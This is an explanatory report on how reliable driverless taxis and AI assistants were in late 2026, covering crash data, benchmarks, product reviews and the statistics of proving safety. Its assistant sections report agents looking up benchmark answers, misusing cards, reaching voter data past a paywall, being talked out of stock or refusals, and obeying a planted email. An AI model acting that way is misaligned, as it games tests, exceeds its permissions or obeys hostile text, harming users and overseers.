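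Mileage gives a rough check on how many Tesla cars were in use. Waymo's cars average about 1,000 miles a week each. If Tesla's average the same, its highest-mileage week in October required about 550 cars. About 810 were on the Texas register at the time.

Dow (2026) reported in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* that Tesla's total of driverless miles passed a million in early September. The total stood at about 3.3 million in the third week of October. On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not make clear whether this included supervised driving. If every mile was driverless, Tesla averaged about 1.1 million miles a week for six weeks, twice its best October week. That is possible, since the fleet more than doubled in that time, but the change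 in wording from "unsupervised" to "autonomous" is a reason to wait for a breakdown of supervised and driverless miles.

Zoox runs a small vehicle that has no steering wheel and seats passengers facing each other. The company began offering free public rides in Las Vegas in September 2025 and started charging for them in August 2026.

### The Chinese services and the trucks

Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026) reports a ranking by the research firm Autnmy AI that put Waymo first. It placed three Chinese companies ahead of both Zoox and Tesla, the company Americans tend to see as Waymo's main rival. The firm's scoring method is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check the order. Baidu's high place is believable, though, because it reported 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, or about 240,000 a week, roughly as many as Waymo was giving at the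 time.

The safety of the Chinese services is harder to assess because none of them publishes crash and mileage data in as much detail as Waymo does. They also rely on remote staff. Pony.ai said in 2025 that it had one remote assistant for every 20 cars.

Driverless trucks are at an earlier stage. Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025. Within weeks, at the truck manufacturer's request, it put someone back in the driver's seat to observe but not to drive. California had no driverless heavy trucks, partly because trade unions opposed them, as FreightWaves' *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* explains. In 2026 the state approved testing. Its new rules, summarised in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, also set standards for remote staff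 and let officials order driverless vehicles out of an emergency area.

### How Cruise ended

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was Waymo's closest American rival until October 2023. On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. Cruise cars normally pulled over after a collision, and the system had not detected where she was.

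Cruise's handling of the aftermath hurt the company as much as the crash did. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said Cruise had at first left the dragging out of its account, and suspended its permits on 24 October. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators. Fortune (2024) reported that by May 2024 Cruise was driving again in a few cities, but with safety drivers. That December, General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, and moved the work to driver assistance for private cars.

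Forecasters should allow for such reversals. Cruise was carrying paying passengers in driverless cars 16 months before it lost its permits. The number of companies with permits to test with a driver in California has also fallen, from a peak of 58 to 36, according to a briefing for the California State Assembly.

### Tesla's week in Austin and Waymo's spring

In late October 2026 Musk wrote that Tesla's race against Waymo in Austin "was never a real contest". He was replying to a Robotaxi Tracker chart that showed Tesla at 438,000 driverless miles a week in the city and Waymo at 406,000. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, traced Tesla's figure to the single week ending on 18 October and Waymo's to an average for April to June.

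Waymo's own tables confirm this. Its cars had driven 15.789 million rider-only miles in Austin by the end of March and 21.064 million by the end of June. That is 5.275 million miles in 13 weeks, or about 406,000 a week. The same calculation works for the other cities in the tables.

| Area | Waymo's average week, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 1.18 million miles |
| Los Angeles | 1.18 million |
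| Phoenix | 0.89 million |
| Austin | 0.41 million |
| Atlanta | 0.25 million |
| All five | 3.90 million |

Tesla's mileage in Austin jumped 30 percent in the week Musk celebrated, from about 337,000 miles the week before, which was well below Waymo's spring average. If Waymo's driving in Austin grew by just 8 percent between spring and October, Waymo was still ahead that week. Outsiders can't check this yet because Waymo publishes its figures about three months after each quarter ends. Those for October to December are due around the end of March 2027 and will be a quarterly average, so the fair comparison will be with Tesla's average for the same quarter.

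Across all its markets, Tesla drove 558,000 miles in its best week, a seventh of Waymo's 3.9 million. Like Musk's comparison, this one is flawed because it sets Tesla's October against Waymo's spring, but the gap is too large for a few months to explain. Waymo's total also leaves out its driving in Dallas, Houston, Miami and other newer cities, which the tables do not cover. But if Tesla really averaged 1.1 million driverless miles a week in November, the ratio had already fallen from seven to one to less than four to one.

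Miles also measure only how much a fleet drives. They include trips with nobody aboard, such as when a car circles between customers.

### Why Waymo left the freeways twice in one year

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. By autumn 2026 it offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

The Washington Times (2026) reported that Waymo cars in the Phoenix area drove past signs about closed ramps and into construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven more drove between the cones of a lane closure in the Bay Area. Waymo stopped all freeway rides that month. On 8 June it decided on a software recall, which means updating the cars without taking them to a garage. The recall covers 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*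 (2026).

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a car could enter a work zone at speed because it gave too much weight to avoiding other dangers on the freeway, because it did not recognise the zone, or both. A failure to recognise the zone calls for better perception, whereas entering a recognised zone to avoid some other danger means the software weighed the risks wrongly. That second fault is less of a problem on a city street, where a car can usually brake when its software is uncertain. At 65 miles an hour braking is itself dangerous, so the software has to weigh the risk of a crash from behind against the risk of entering a closed lane.

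*Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports that freeway rides returned on 29 July. The fix lasted until 5 November, when three Waymos drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

On 11 November, California's DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar it from testing or giving rides on any freeway in the state, and the order became public six days later. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, quotes the department's reason: "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrections. The department called the freeway driving an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo answered that the November incidents on US 101 had caused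 no collisions or injuries, and paused freeway rides in all its other markets while it reviewed how its cars perform there.

Both statements can be true. People work on foot in these zones, a few feet from where the cars were driving, and the lack of injuries in so few incidents is weak evidence about the risk. The ban is to last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Neither the DMV nor Waymo appears to have announced an end to it. Waymo still gives more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets.

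### Crash rates against human drivers

The best independent study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. Companies must report even minor scrapes by their driverless cars, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. To make the crash counts comparable, the researchers read the companies' reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 percent of them to the police.

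Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 of those crashes over about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same places and years would have had about 200 over that distance, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower. It was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40 percent less often.

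Waymo publishes a larger comparison of its own, based on public crash reports and a peer-reviewed method.

| | IIHS study | Waymo's data |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless distance | About 50 million miles, to the end of 2024 | 271.3 million miles, to June 2026 |
| Human comparison | Police-reported crashes in the same places and years | Police-reported crashes on ordinary streets in the same counties, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most |
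| Crashes with any injury | 81 percent fewer | 82 percent fewer |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | No separate figure | 95 percent fewer, about 3 where human drivers would have had 58 |

The agreement on injuries is reassuring because the IIHS researchers classified the crashes themselves, but they had to take the mileage from Waymo, the only company that supplied it. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that without mileage from Zoox and others, nobody can calculate how often those companies' cars crash.

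One objection to Waymo's figures is that they raise the human injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be about 74 percent lower.

The comparison group matters because "human drivers" includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars. A sober driver in a new car sets a higher standard. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re examined the effect of newer cars using insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90 percent fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer cars explain little of the difference. Waymo has no equivalent figure for sober and attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

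Quartz (2026) also reports criticism that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance and that the most severe crashes are rare. Waymo says it has not driven enough to compare deaths separately. The human benchmark excludes freeways, and the IIHS data end before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public, so neither study measures how safe Waymo is on the roads where California has banned it. Crash counts also leave out harm that involves no collision, such as the ambulance delayed during the San Francisco blackout.

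There is much less data on Tesla's taxis. In January 2026 Electrek estimated that they crashed about once every 55,000 miles, most of them with a safety monitor on board, while American drivers had one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. Two corrections remove most of this ninefold gap. If 22 percent of Tesla's crashes were serious enough to be reported to police, as in the IIHS study, its rate becomes one in 250,000 miles. The human figure also counts each crash once, but a crash involves about 1.8 vehicles on average, so an individual car is in a police-reported crash about every 300,000 miles. On these assumptions Tesla's taxis crashed slightly more often than ordinary cars, even though most had a monitor. The share of minor crashes may differ at Tesla, and the sample was small, so this estimate cannot show whether its driverless taxis are safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

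### Private cars that need no supervision

No carmaker sells a car that can drive itself while everyone aboard sleeps. The systems widely available to buyers, such as Ford's BlueCruise, General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Full Self-Driving, are all Level 2.

Even Level 3, where the driver may look away but must take over when asked, has hardly spread since Honda leased its 100 cars in 2021. IIHS calls such vehicles very rare. Mercedes-Benz sold a Level 3 system in Germany, California and Nevada, mainly for slow motorway traffic, but left it out of its revised S-Class in early 2026. China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, one limited to 50 kilometres an hour in traffic jams and the other to 80 on certain expressways. At first, only fleet operators could run them, as a trial, and the public could not buy them.

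Waymo could withdraw its taxis from freeways and still earn money on other streets, but a carmaker that disabled self-driving on freeways would take away a feature its customers had paid for.

### Where each service stands on the ladder

| Service | Highest rung reached | Doubts, or what the next rung requires |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | City service, in many cities | All-season service needs 20 metropolitan areas, five with regular snow |
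| Tesla | City service, probably | Availability, and remote staff who can drive the car at low speed |
| Zoox | City service in Las Vegas, possibly | Whether riders can choose their own addresses |
| Baidu and Pony.ai | City service, in several Chinese cities | No published record of service through regular snow in five cities |
| WeRide | City service in Abu Dhabi, probably | A much larger network, including snowy cities |
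| Private cars | None | A car whose maker lets the person in the driver's seat sleep on the motorway |

Tesla has offered driverless rides in Dallas and Houston since 18 April, far longer than the 90 days this rung requires. But Reuters sometimes found no cars there in July, so a strict judge might not accept that any adult could book a ride. The rung also excludes remote driving, which Tesla keeps as a last resort. Zoox passed 90 days of paid rides in Las Vegas in November. It started with a few fixed stops at hotels and attractions, and a service limited to such stops would not count. Aurora's trucks don't fit any rung because the ladder covers only passenger services. Their nearest equivalent is the seaport truck that SAE gives as an example of Level 4.

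Waymo is closest to the next rung, which requires a full year of public rides in five places with regular snow. It operates in 15 metropolitan areas, but at most one of them, Denver, has regular snow.

All these services are Level 4 because their operators decide where the cars may go. A Level 5 car would have to drive outside those areas, including in ordinary snow, through motorway roadworks and where a police officer is directing traffic. It could refuse to cross a flooded road, but it would have to recognise the flood and stop in time, which Waymo's software failed to do in May. For now, no driverless taxi will take the motorway from Phoenix to Flagstaff on a snowy January morning, though a licensed driver can.

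## Checking what AI assistants can be relied on for in late 2026

Regulators and insurers count driverless taxi crashes, but nobody keeps a comparable record for AI assistants. The evidence on assistants comes from benchmarks, surveys and reviewers' logs, and it is best for software work and worst for errands that involve spending money.

### Answering questions

Grégoire Mialon and colleagues published GAIA, the best-known test built for general assistants, in November 2023. A person with patience and a web browser can answer its 466 questions. For one of them, an assistant has to find a register of clinical trials on a US government website, pick out the right trial and read off how many people enrolled. Every answer is a number, a name or a short list, so a program can mark it.

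On GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, people got 92 percent of the questions right in 2023, while GPT-4 with plug-ins got about 15 percent. By autumn 2025, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached about 75 percent in tests by a Princeton-led team. The top entries on GAIA's own leaderboard have since come close to the human score.

A high GAIA score shows that an assistant can find and combine facts when one correct answer exists, but not that it can run errands. The scores may also overstate what newer agents can do, because the answers to about a third of the questions are public. The Princeton team found some agents searching for the benchmark online instead of working out the answer.

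Questions about voting rules are a harder everyday test, since the rules differ by state and change between elections. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a study that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned before the US midterms. The researchers put common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word, to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. Some of these errors were harmless, but 5.9 percent of all answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

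Products varied widely around the average. Gardner puts the share of wrong or outdated answers at about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT. The other four averaged about 7 percent, if all seven products answered the same number of questions. In Spanish, 32 percent of the voting questions led to a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English.

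Anthropic objected that the researchers had reached Claude partly through its developer interface, where some safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers there with those on the website and found them similar, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's report on the study. Part of the October sample may also come from an older version of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on 20 October that ChatGPT now had voting information compiled with state and local election officials.

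Other tests found higher error rates, partly because they measured different things. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a September study that counted omissions as well as errors and found that nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers were incomplete or outdated. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides that found basic errors at a rate of 48 percent in the worst case.

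### Software work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures software agents by their *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, and a model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes. To estimate the horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and gives the same tasks to each model. It then fits a curve that shows how the model's success rate falls as the human time rises, and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent.

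In March 2025 METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at about an hour, and found that the best models' time horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours. The 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 6 to 98 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough for the model to fail. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since.

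Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how one engineer supervising Claude translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs with about 535,000 lines of code, into Rust in 11 days. Anthropic makes Claude and owns Bun, so the project also advertised its model. Translation also has an unusually clear goal, because the old program shows what the new one should do.

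A 50 percent success rate is too low for most tasks people would delegate, and time horizons shrink quickly as the required rate rises. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent success but 27 minutes at 80 percent.

Code can also pass an automatic test without being ready to use. In 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from real open-source projects. Its code passed the tests 38 percent of the time, but none of it was good enough to add to the projects as it stood, often because the documentation or the model's own tests were inadequate. Today's models are far better, but automatic tests can still miss problems like these.

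### Operating a computer or phone

OSWorld, which Tianbao Xie and colleagues published in April 2024, tests whether a model can use a desktop computer. It has 369 tasks in ordinary programs such as a browser, a spreadsheet and an email client. One task is to update a bookkeeping sheet from a folder of recent transactions. The model looks at the screen and uses the mouse and keyboard, and a script then checks whether the files and settings are correct.

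In 2024 the best model completed 12 percent of the tasks in a test of computer use, and people completed 72 percent. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 75 percent for GPT-5.4 on a corrected version of the test. The people in the 2024 test were computer science students who had not used the particular programs before. Most people know their own email client well, so these scores don't show that GPT-5.4 uses a computer better than the computer's owner does.

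The research group Epoch AI found in October 2025 that many OSWorld tasks hardly test use of the screen. About 15 percent needed only typed commands, and in another 30 percent the model could write a script instead of clicking through a program. Roughly a tenth of the tasks contained serious errors. In July 2025, METR estimated that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on computer-use tests than on software tasks. The later OSWorld scores suggest that the gap has narrowed, but they don't show by how much.

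The best evidence about phone assistants comes from reviews of Siri AI, which Apple released in September 2026, 15 months late. *A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (Pogue, 2026) logs a hectic day of travel. Eleven of the first 14 requests were for information. In the other three, Siri split a restaurant bill, corrected a word in a text message and sent a photo to Pogue's wife.

Two of Pogue's requests went wrong. Siri failed to find a photo of him with Apple's Tim Cook, and when he asked for the closest food, it sent him to a vending machine inside a locked government building. The failed photo search did little harm because he could see at once that it had failed. But the answer about food looked correct, and he found the mistake only after running there in 98-degree heat.

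Pogue had earlier tested the released version of Siri with 125 requests. Snell (2026), in *David Pogue tests Siri AI*, agrees with Pogue's favourable verdict and writes that the failures show where Apple needs to connect Siri to more apps, including Health. Moren (2026), who used test versions over the summer, reports in *iOS 27 Review* that Siri found and played an old episode of a podcast he didn't subscribe to, and added a flight from a web page to his calendar. But he warns that it still misunderstands requests and makes things up.

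The podcaster podfeet (2026) reports in *Siri Successes and Failures* that Siri was excellent at searching personal information. It found a thank-you email for a donation from July 2025, and gave the date and time for collecting an order. It was less reliable at carrying out actions. It usually created reminders and sent Telegram messages, but sometimes it required the phone to be unlocked first or replied that it could not send a Telegram. A command to open the garage door could take 5 to 10 seconds to go through. Heer (2026), in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, was impressed by the new Siri but found it slow at simple jobs, such as pausing audio.

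These reviewers chose their own requests and know Apple's products unusually well, so ordinary users could succeed less often. But they agree that Siri AI is good at finding things in a user's own messages and emails. Viticci (2026), in *iOS and iPadOS 27*, calls the results "hit or miss" and notes that Siri AI lacks the agent features of Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's ChatGPT Work. Its advantage over them is that it connects closely to the phone's own apps.

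### Errands that spend money or commit the user

There is no long-running series like METR's for errands. One of the more careful tests is *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), in which Tianci Xue and colleagues gave web agents 300 everyday tasks on 136 live websites. OpenAI's Operator completed 61 percent and Anthropic's computer-use agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 56 percent. On tasks that took a person at least 11 steps, the rates fell to 43 and 32 percent.

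Those results date from April 2025. Both companies have released much stronger agents since, so the results are a lower limit on what agents can do now. Finding the right product on a website is also easier than being trusted to pay for it. The Princeton team that ran GAIA found agents misusing customers' credit cards in simulated flight bookings.

Other people may also try to take advantage of an agent that controls money. In late 2025 The Wall Street Journal let an agent based on Claude run a vending machine in its newsroom. Journalists talked it into giving away its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt. Anthropic had invited them to test the agent's weaknesses, and few customers would try so hard. But a seller who deals with thousands of shopping agents has a reason to look for arguments that work on them.

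OpenAI has had trouble turning shopping errands into a product. In September 2025 it began letting Americans buy goods inside ChatGPT. In March 2026 it said the first version had not been flexible enough, handed checkout back to merchants and focused on helping people find products.

### How much people delegate

People use assistants mostly for information and drafts. In a Pew Research Center survey, about half of American adults reported using AI chatbots, and about 42 percent of those users searched for information with them (cited in McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*).

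Figures on delegation depend on what counts as a task. In September 2025, economists working with OpenAI reported that in a large sample of ChatGPT messages, 49 percent asked for information or advice, 40 percent asked ChatGPT to do something, and 11 percent did neither. But most of the requests to do something were for text or code that the user would then read and use, rather than for ChatGPT to act in another application, which is the kind of delegation a general assistant must handle.

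Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10 percent of US conversations on Claude's website and apps touched on politics on Election Day. Most people wanted information, such as how to register. People were much more likely to ask for help deciding when the contest was obscure, such as a judicial race or a ballot measure. An Anthropic spokesman told NPR that, in a sample from late September, users asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about one US conversation in 10,000.

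Low demand only partly explains that figure, because chatbots also try to refuse such requests. NPR tested five of them on New York races, and all five at first declined to recommend candidates. Bot Mutiny describes how the reporters got around most of the refusals by saying they were in a hurry. Within two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini had listed candidates for a fictional liberal and a fictional conservative. OpenAI objected that the experiment set out to elicit a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. The objection is fair if the test is used to estimate how often this happens, but the test does show that users can easily talk most of these chatbots out of a refusal.

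### What limits delegation besides ability

Even an assistant that could do every task would need permission to act. Strict rules make it less useful. Siri, for example, could not turn on an accessibility feature that it had recommended, so podfeet had to do it. Loose rules let an assistant do things that nobody intended. In October 2026, *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* (Curi and Isenstadt, 2026) reported that, by Anthropic's account, Claude had obtained the data on its own. Georgia officials gave a milder account in *Claude AI accessed publicly available Georgia voter data, Anthropic confirms* (Compton, 2026), saying that Claude obtained publicly available data through the state's data hub and did not enter the voter registration system. Even on that account, anyone who gives an assistant a task has to consider how it might get the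 answer.

*Access* depends on other companies. When podfeet needed to change a reservation at a Las Vegas hotel, the hotel's website required a phone call. Siri found the confirmation number in an email and displayed it while the phone was ringing, but the podcaster had to make the call. Some companies object to agents altogether. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser agent that shopped on Amazon for its users. Amazon argued that such an agent must identify itself and respect a shop's decision to exclude it. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should have the same rights as the customer. If shops can exclude agents, better models alone won't let an assistant buy from every shop.

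A language model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, so hostile text hidden on the page can work as an instruction. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. In one of OpenAI's own tests, a user asked an agent only for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email caused it to send the user's boss a letter of resignation.

Defences against prompt injection have improved. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that 23.6 percent of its test attacks on a browser agent succeeded without special protection, and 11.2 percent with it. By November, a newer model with better safeguards had cut the rate to about 1 percent. But an attacker can plant the same text on thousands of pages, and OpenAI wrote in December that the problem is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Requiring approval for every payment and message limits the damage, but the user then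 has to stay involved.

Liability is another obstacle. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, software can form a binding contract even if no person has reviewed what it did, so a user whose assistant books a non-refundable room for the wrong week may have to pay for it. The user could try to recover the money from the assistant's maker, but consumer software terms usually limit the maker's responsibility. A human travel agent would often be insured against the same mistake.

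Checking takes time too. Suppose an errand takes ten minutes by hand, and an assistant gets it right 90 percent of the time. If the user needs one minute to check the result and redoes the failures by hand, the errand takes two minutes on average. If the check takes nine minutes, the average is ten minutes and delegation saves no time. Looking up a voting deadline is close to the second case, because the surest check is to open the election office's website, where the user could have found the answer anyway. Programmers can run thousands of automatic tests on an agent's code in minutes, which is probably one reason delegation has gone furthest in software.

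### Where current products stand on the ladder

| Rung | Status in December 2026 | Evidence, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Single errand | Reached | Web agents completed more than half of 300 tasks on live websites in 2025, and outsiders had chosen the tasks. |
| Agent for one trade | Reached | Programmers can buy agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and check the results. |
| Supervised assistant | Not demonstrated, possibly close | No published test covers 100 everyday tasks across ten unrelated applications, including a bank. |
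| Unsupervised assistant | Not reached | It would have to complete 99 tasks of 100, with no approval in advance for payments or messages. |
| Assistant that learns the job | Not demonstrated | Several products store facts about their users, but the rung requires corrections to hold for six months. |
| Stand-in for an employee | Not reached | Employers have not given half of their human assistants' posts to software. |

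The supervised assistant is the hardest rung to judge. It requires 90 successes in 100. Operator scored 61 percent in April 2025, but that result is too old to rule out today's agents reaching 90. Pogue made about the right number of requests, 125, but he chose them himself, and some only asked for information, such as his driving licence number. Siri AI also lacks connections to some of the apps the rung would require. ChatGPT Work and Claude Cowork are stronger candidates because they can carry out longer tasks.

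An independent tester could cheaply find out what AI assistants can be relied on for by collecting 100 real errands from ordinary users, then choosing a product to test on them and publishing every failure. The tester should also record which errands failed because a bank or shop refused access, since a better model would not fix those.

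## Calculating how much reliability is still missing

To see how much reliability is missing, it makes more sense to count failures than to compare success rates. Waymo gives over 500,000 rides a week, so if 99 percent went well, more than 5,000 a week would still go badly. By the measure that RAND, an American research institute, used in 2016, people in the United States drove 99.9999989 percent of their miles without a death. A car that drove 99 percent of its miles without a death would be about one percentage point behind them but would kill people more than 900,000 times as often.

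### What a record without failures proves

Failures this rare are hard to measure because a test may well end before one happens. A short calculation gives the highest reliability that a test without failures can prove.

1. Suppose a car has the same small chance of failing, *r*, on every mile. Its chance of getting through *m* miles without a failure is (1 − r)^m, which is very close to e^(−rm) when *r* is small.
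2. Find the failure rate at which a clean record would be a one-in-twenty fluke, by setting e^(−rm) = 0.05.
3. Take logarithms of both sides. This gives rm = 2.996, so *r* is about 3/m.

A car with a failure rate above 3/*m* per mile would have less than a 5 percent chance of driving *m* miles without a failure. Statisticians therefore call 3/*m* the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate of a car that has done so. By the same calculation, an assistant that completes 100 errands without a mistake could still have a failure rate of 3 percent. It would need about 300 successes in a row to show that it fails at most once in 100.

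In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which a self-driving fleet would have to cover without a death to show that it was no more deadly than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. More common events require far less driving. For reported injuries, which occurred at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without one would be enough.

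### Why a modest improvement takes billions of miles

Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that a fleet is no worse than human drivers. Proving that it is somewhat better takes much more driving, because the fleet will have some deaths and the number depends partly on chance.

If a self-driving fleet were really 20 percent safer than human drivers, it would have about 43 deaths over 5 billion miles, compared with about 54 for human drivers. A count of 43 typically varies by its square root, between six and seven, so a gap of 11 is only just large enough to rule out luck at the 95 percent level. Even over that distance, the fleet would have only an even chance of passing the test. For an 80 percent chance, Kalra and Paddock calculate that it would need 11 billion miles, and a fleet that is 5 percent safer would need 215 billion. Halving the improvement roughly quadruples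 the miles needed.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions of miles, including RAND's, rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This matters little for showing a 20 percent improvement, where the count of deaths is above 40, but it matters a lot for larger improvements. For a fleet with 80 percent fewer deaths, RAND's formula gives 177 million miles, which cannot be right because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 580 million, still far less than the 5 billion needed for a fleet that is 20 percent safer than human drivers.

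RAND's assumption of 100 cars is also out of date. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, one contributor asked why the fleet should be so small, and calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, calculated that Waymo, which was then giving 50,000 rides a week of about five miles each, would need more than 20 years to drive 300 million miles. Waymo later reported driving over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, 300 million miles would take less than a year and a half, but 5 billion miles would still take 24 years.

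### What Waymo's 271 million miles can show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, less than a week of driving short of RAND's 275 million. This doesn't show that Waymo has matched human drivers on deaths, because RAND's figure applies only to a record with no deaths.

In January 2025, a car travelling at about 95 miles an hour hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo waiting at a red light, and a man died. The website Humanoid Liability describes the crash and says Waymo was not at fault. But the death rate for human drivers includes crashes where one of the drivers did nothing wrong, so a fair comparison has to include this death too. Each death raises the upper limit considerably.

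| Deaths in the record | Upper limit after 271.3 million miles, per 100 million | Miles needed to show a rate no higher than 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 275 million |
| One | 1.75 | 435 million |
| Two | 2.32 | 578 million |

The benchmark is uncertain too. Perrone, whose timeline model appears below, uses a human rate of 1.42 deaths per 100 million miles, and at that rate 211 million miles without a death are enough. RAND's figure counts each death once, regardless of how many vehicles were in the crash, so it understates how often an individual car is involved in a fatal crash. But it also includes motorcycles, which are far more dangerous than cars, and excluding them would make the human record harder to match.

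The 3/m bound also assumes that the same system drove every mile, whereas Waymo's total combines many software releases. Waymo says this is normal in road safety research and that recent driving makes up most of the total. Older releases were probably worse, so the combined record may well understate how safe the current software is. But an update can introduce a new fault, and one quarter of driving is too little to tell us much about deaths. Waymo drove about 51 million miles from April to June 2026. If nobody had died in that time, the upper limit would still be 5.9 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate.

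For Level 5, the biggest gap is in where the miles were driven. All of them come from five metropolitan areas without appreciable snow. However many miles a fleet drives in Phoenix, its *m* for snow is still zero, so 3/*m* puts no limit on its failure rate in a Minnesota blizzard.

The evidence is much stronger for injuries than for deaths. RAND's method requires 161 million miles to show a 20 percent reduction in reported injuries. Waymo has driven further than that and had about 80 percent fewer, so luck is not a plausible explanation on the streets it serves. If its cars also cause 80 percent fewer deaths, 580 million miles would probably be enough to show it. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that distance around the end of 2027.

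Simulation offers some evidence sooner. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. However, the company was testing its own product in an area with good driving conditions. Because the test used only crashes between human drivers, it could not reveal kinds of crashes that only a driverless car would have.

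### Why rare situations take longest

Engineers tend to fix common problems first because they see them every day. A test fleet meets badly parked vans every hour, so engineers quickly collect examples and can check within days whether a fix has worked. Waymo's fleet is now large enough to regularly meet even pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars, but it rarely meets a city-wide power cut or a highway patrol car weaving across the lanes to hold back traffic.

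To see how this slows progress, suppose a car cannot yet handle three kinds of situations, and engineers need 100 examples of each kind before they can fix the car's handling of it.

| Kinds of situation | How often each kind occurs | Failures from the whole group | Miles needed for 100 examples of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Once in 10,000 miles | One per 1,000 miles | 1 million |
| 100 | Once in a million miles | One per 10,000 miles | 100 million |
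| 1,000 | Once in 100 million miles | One per 100,000 miles | 10 billion |

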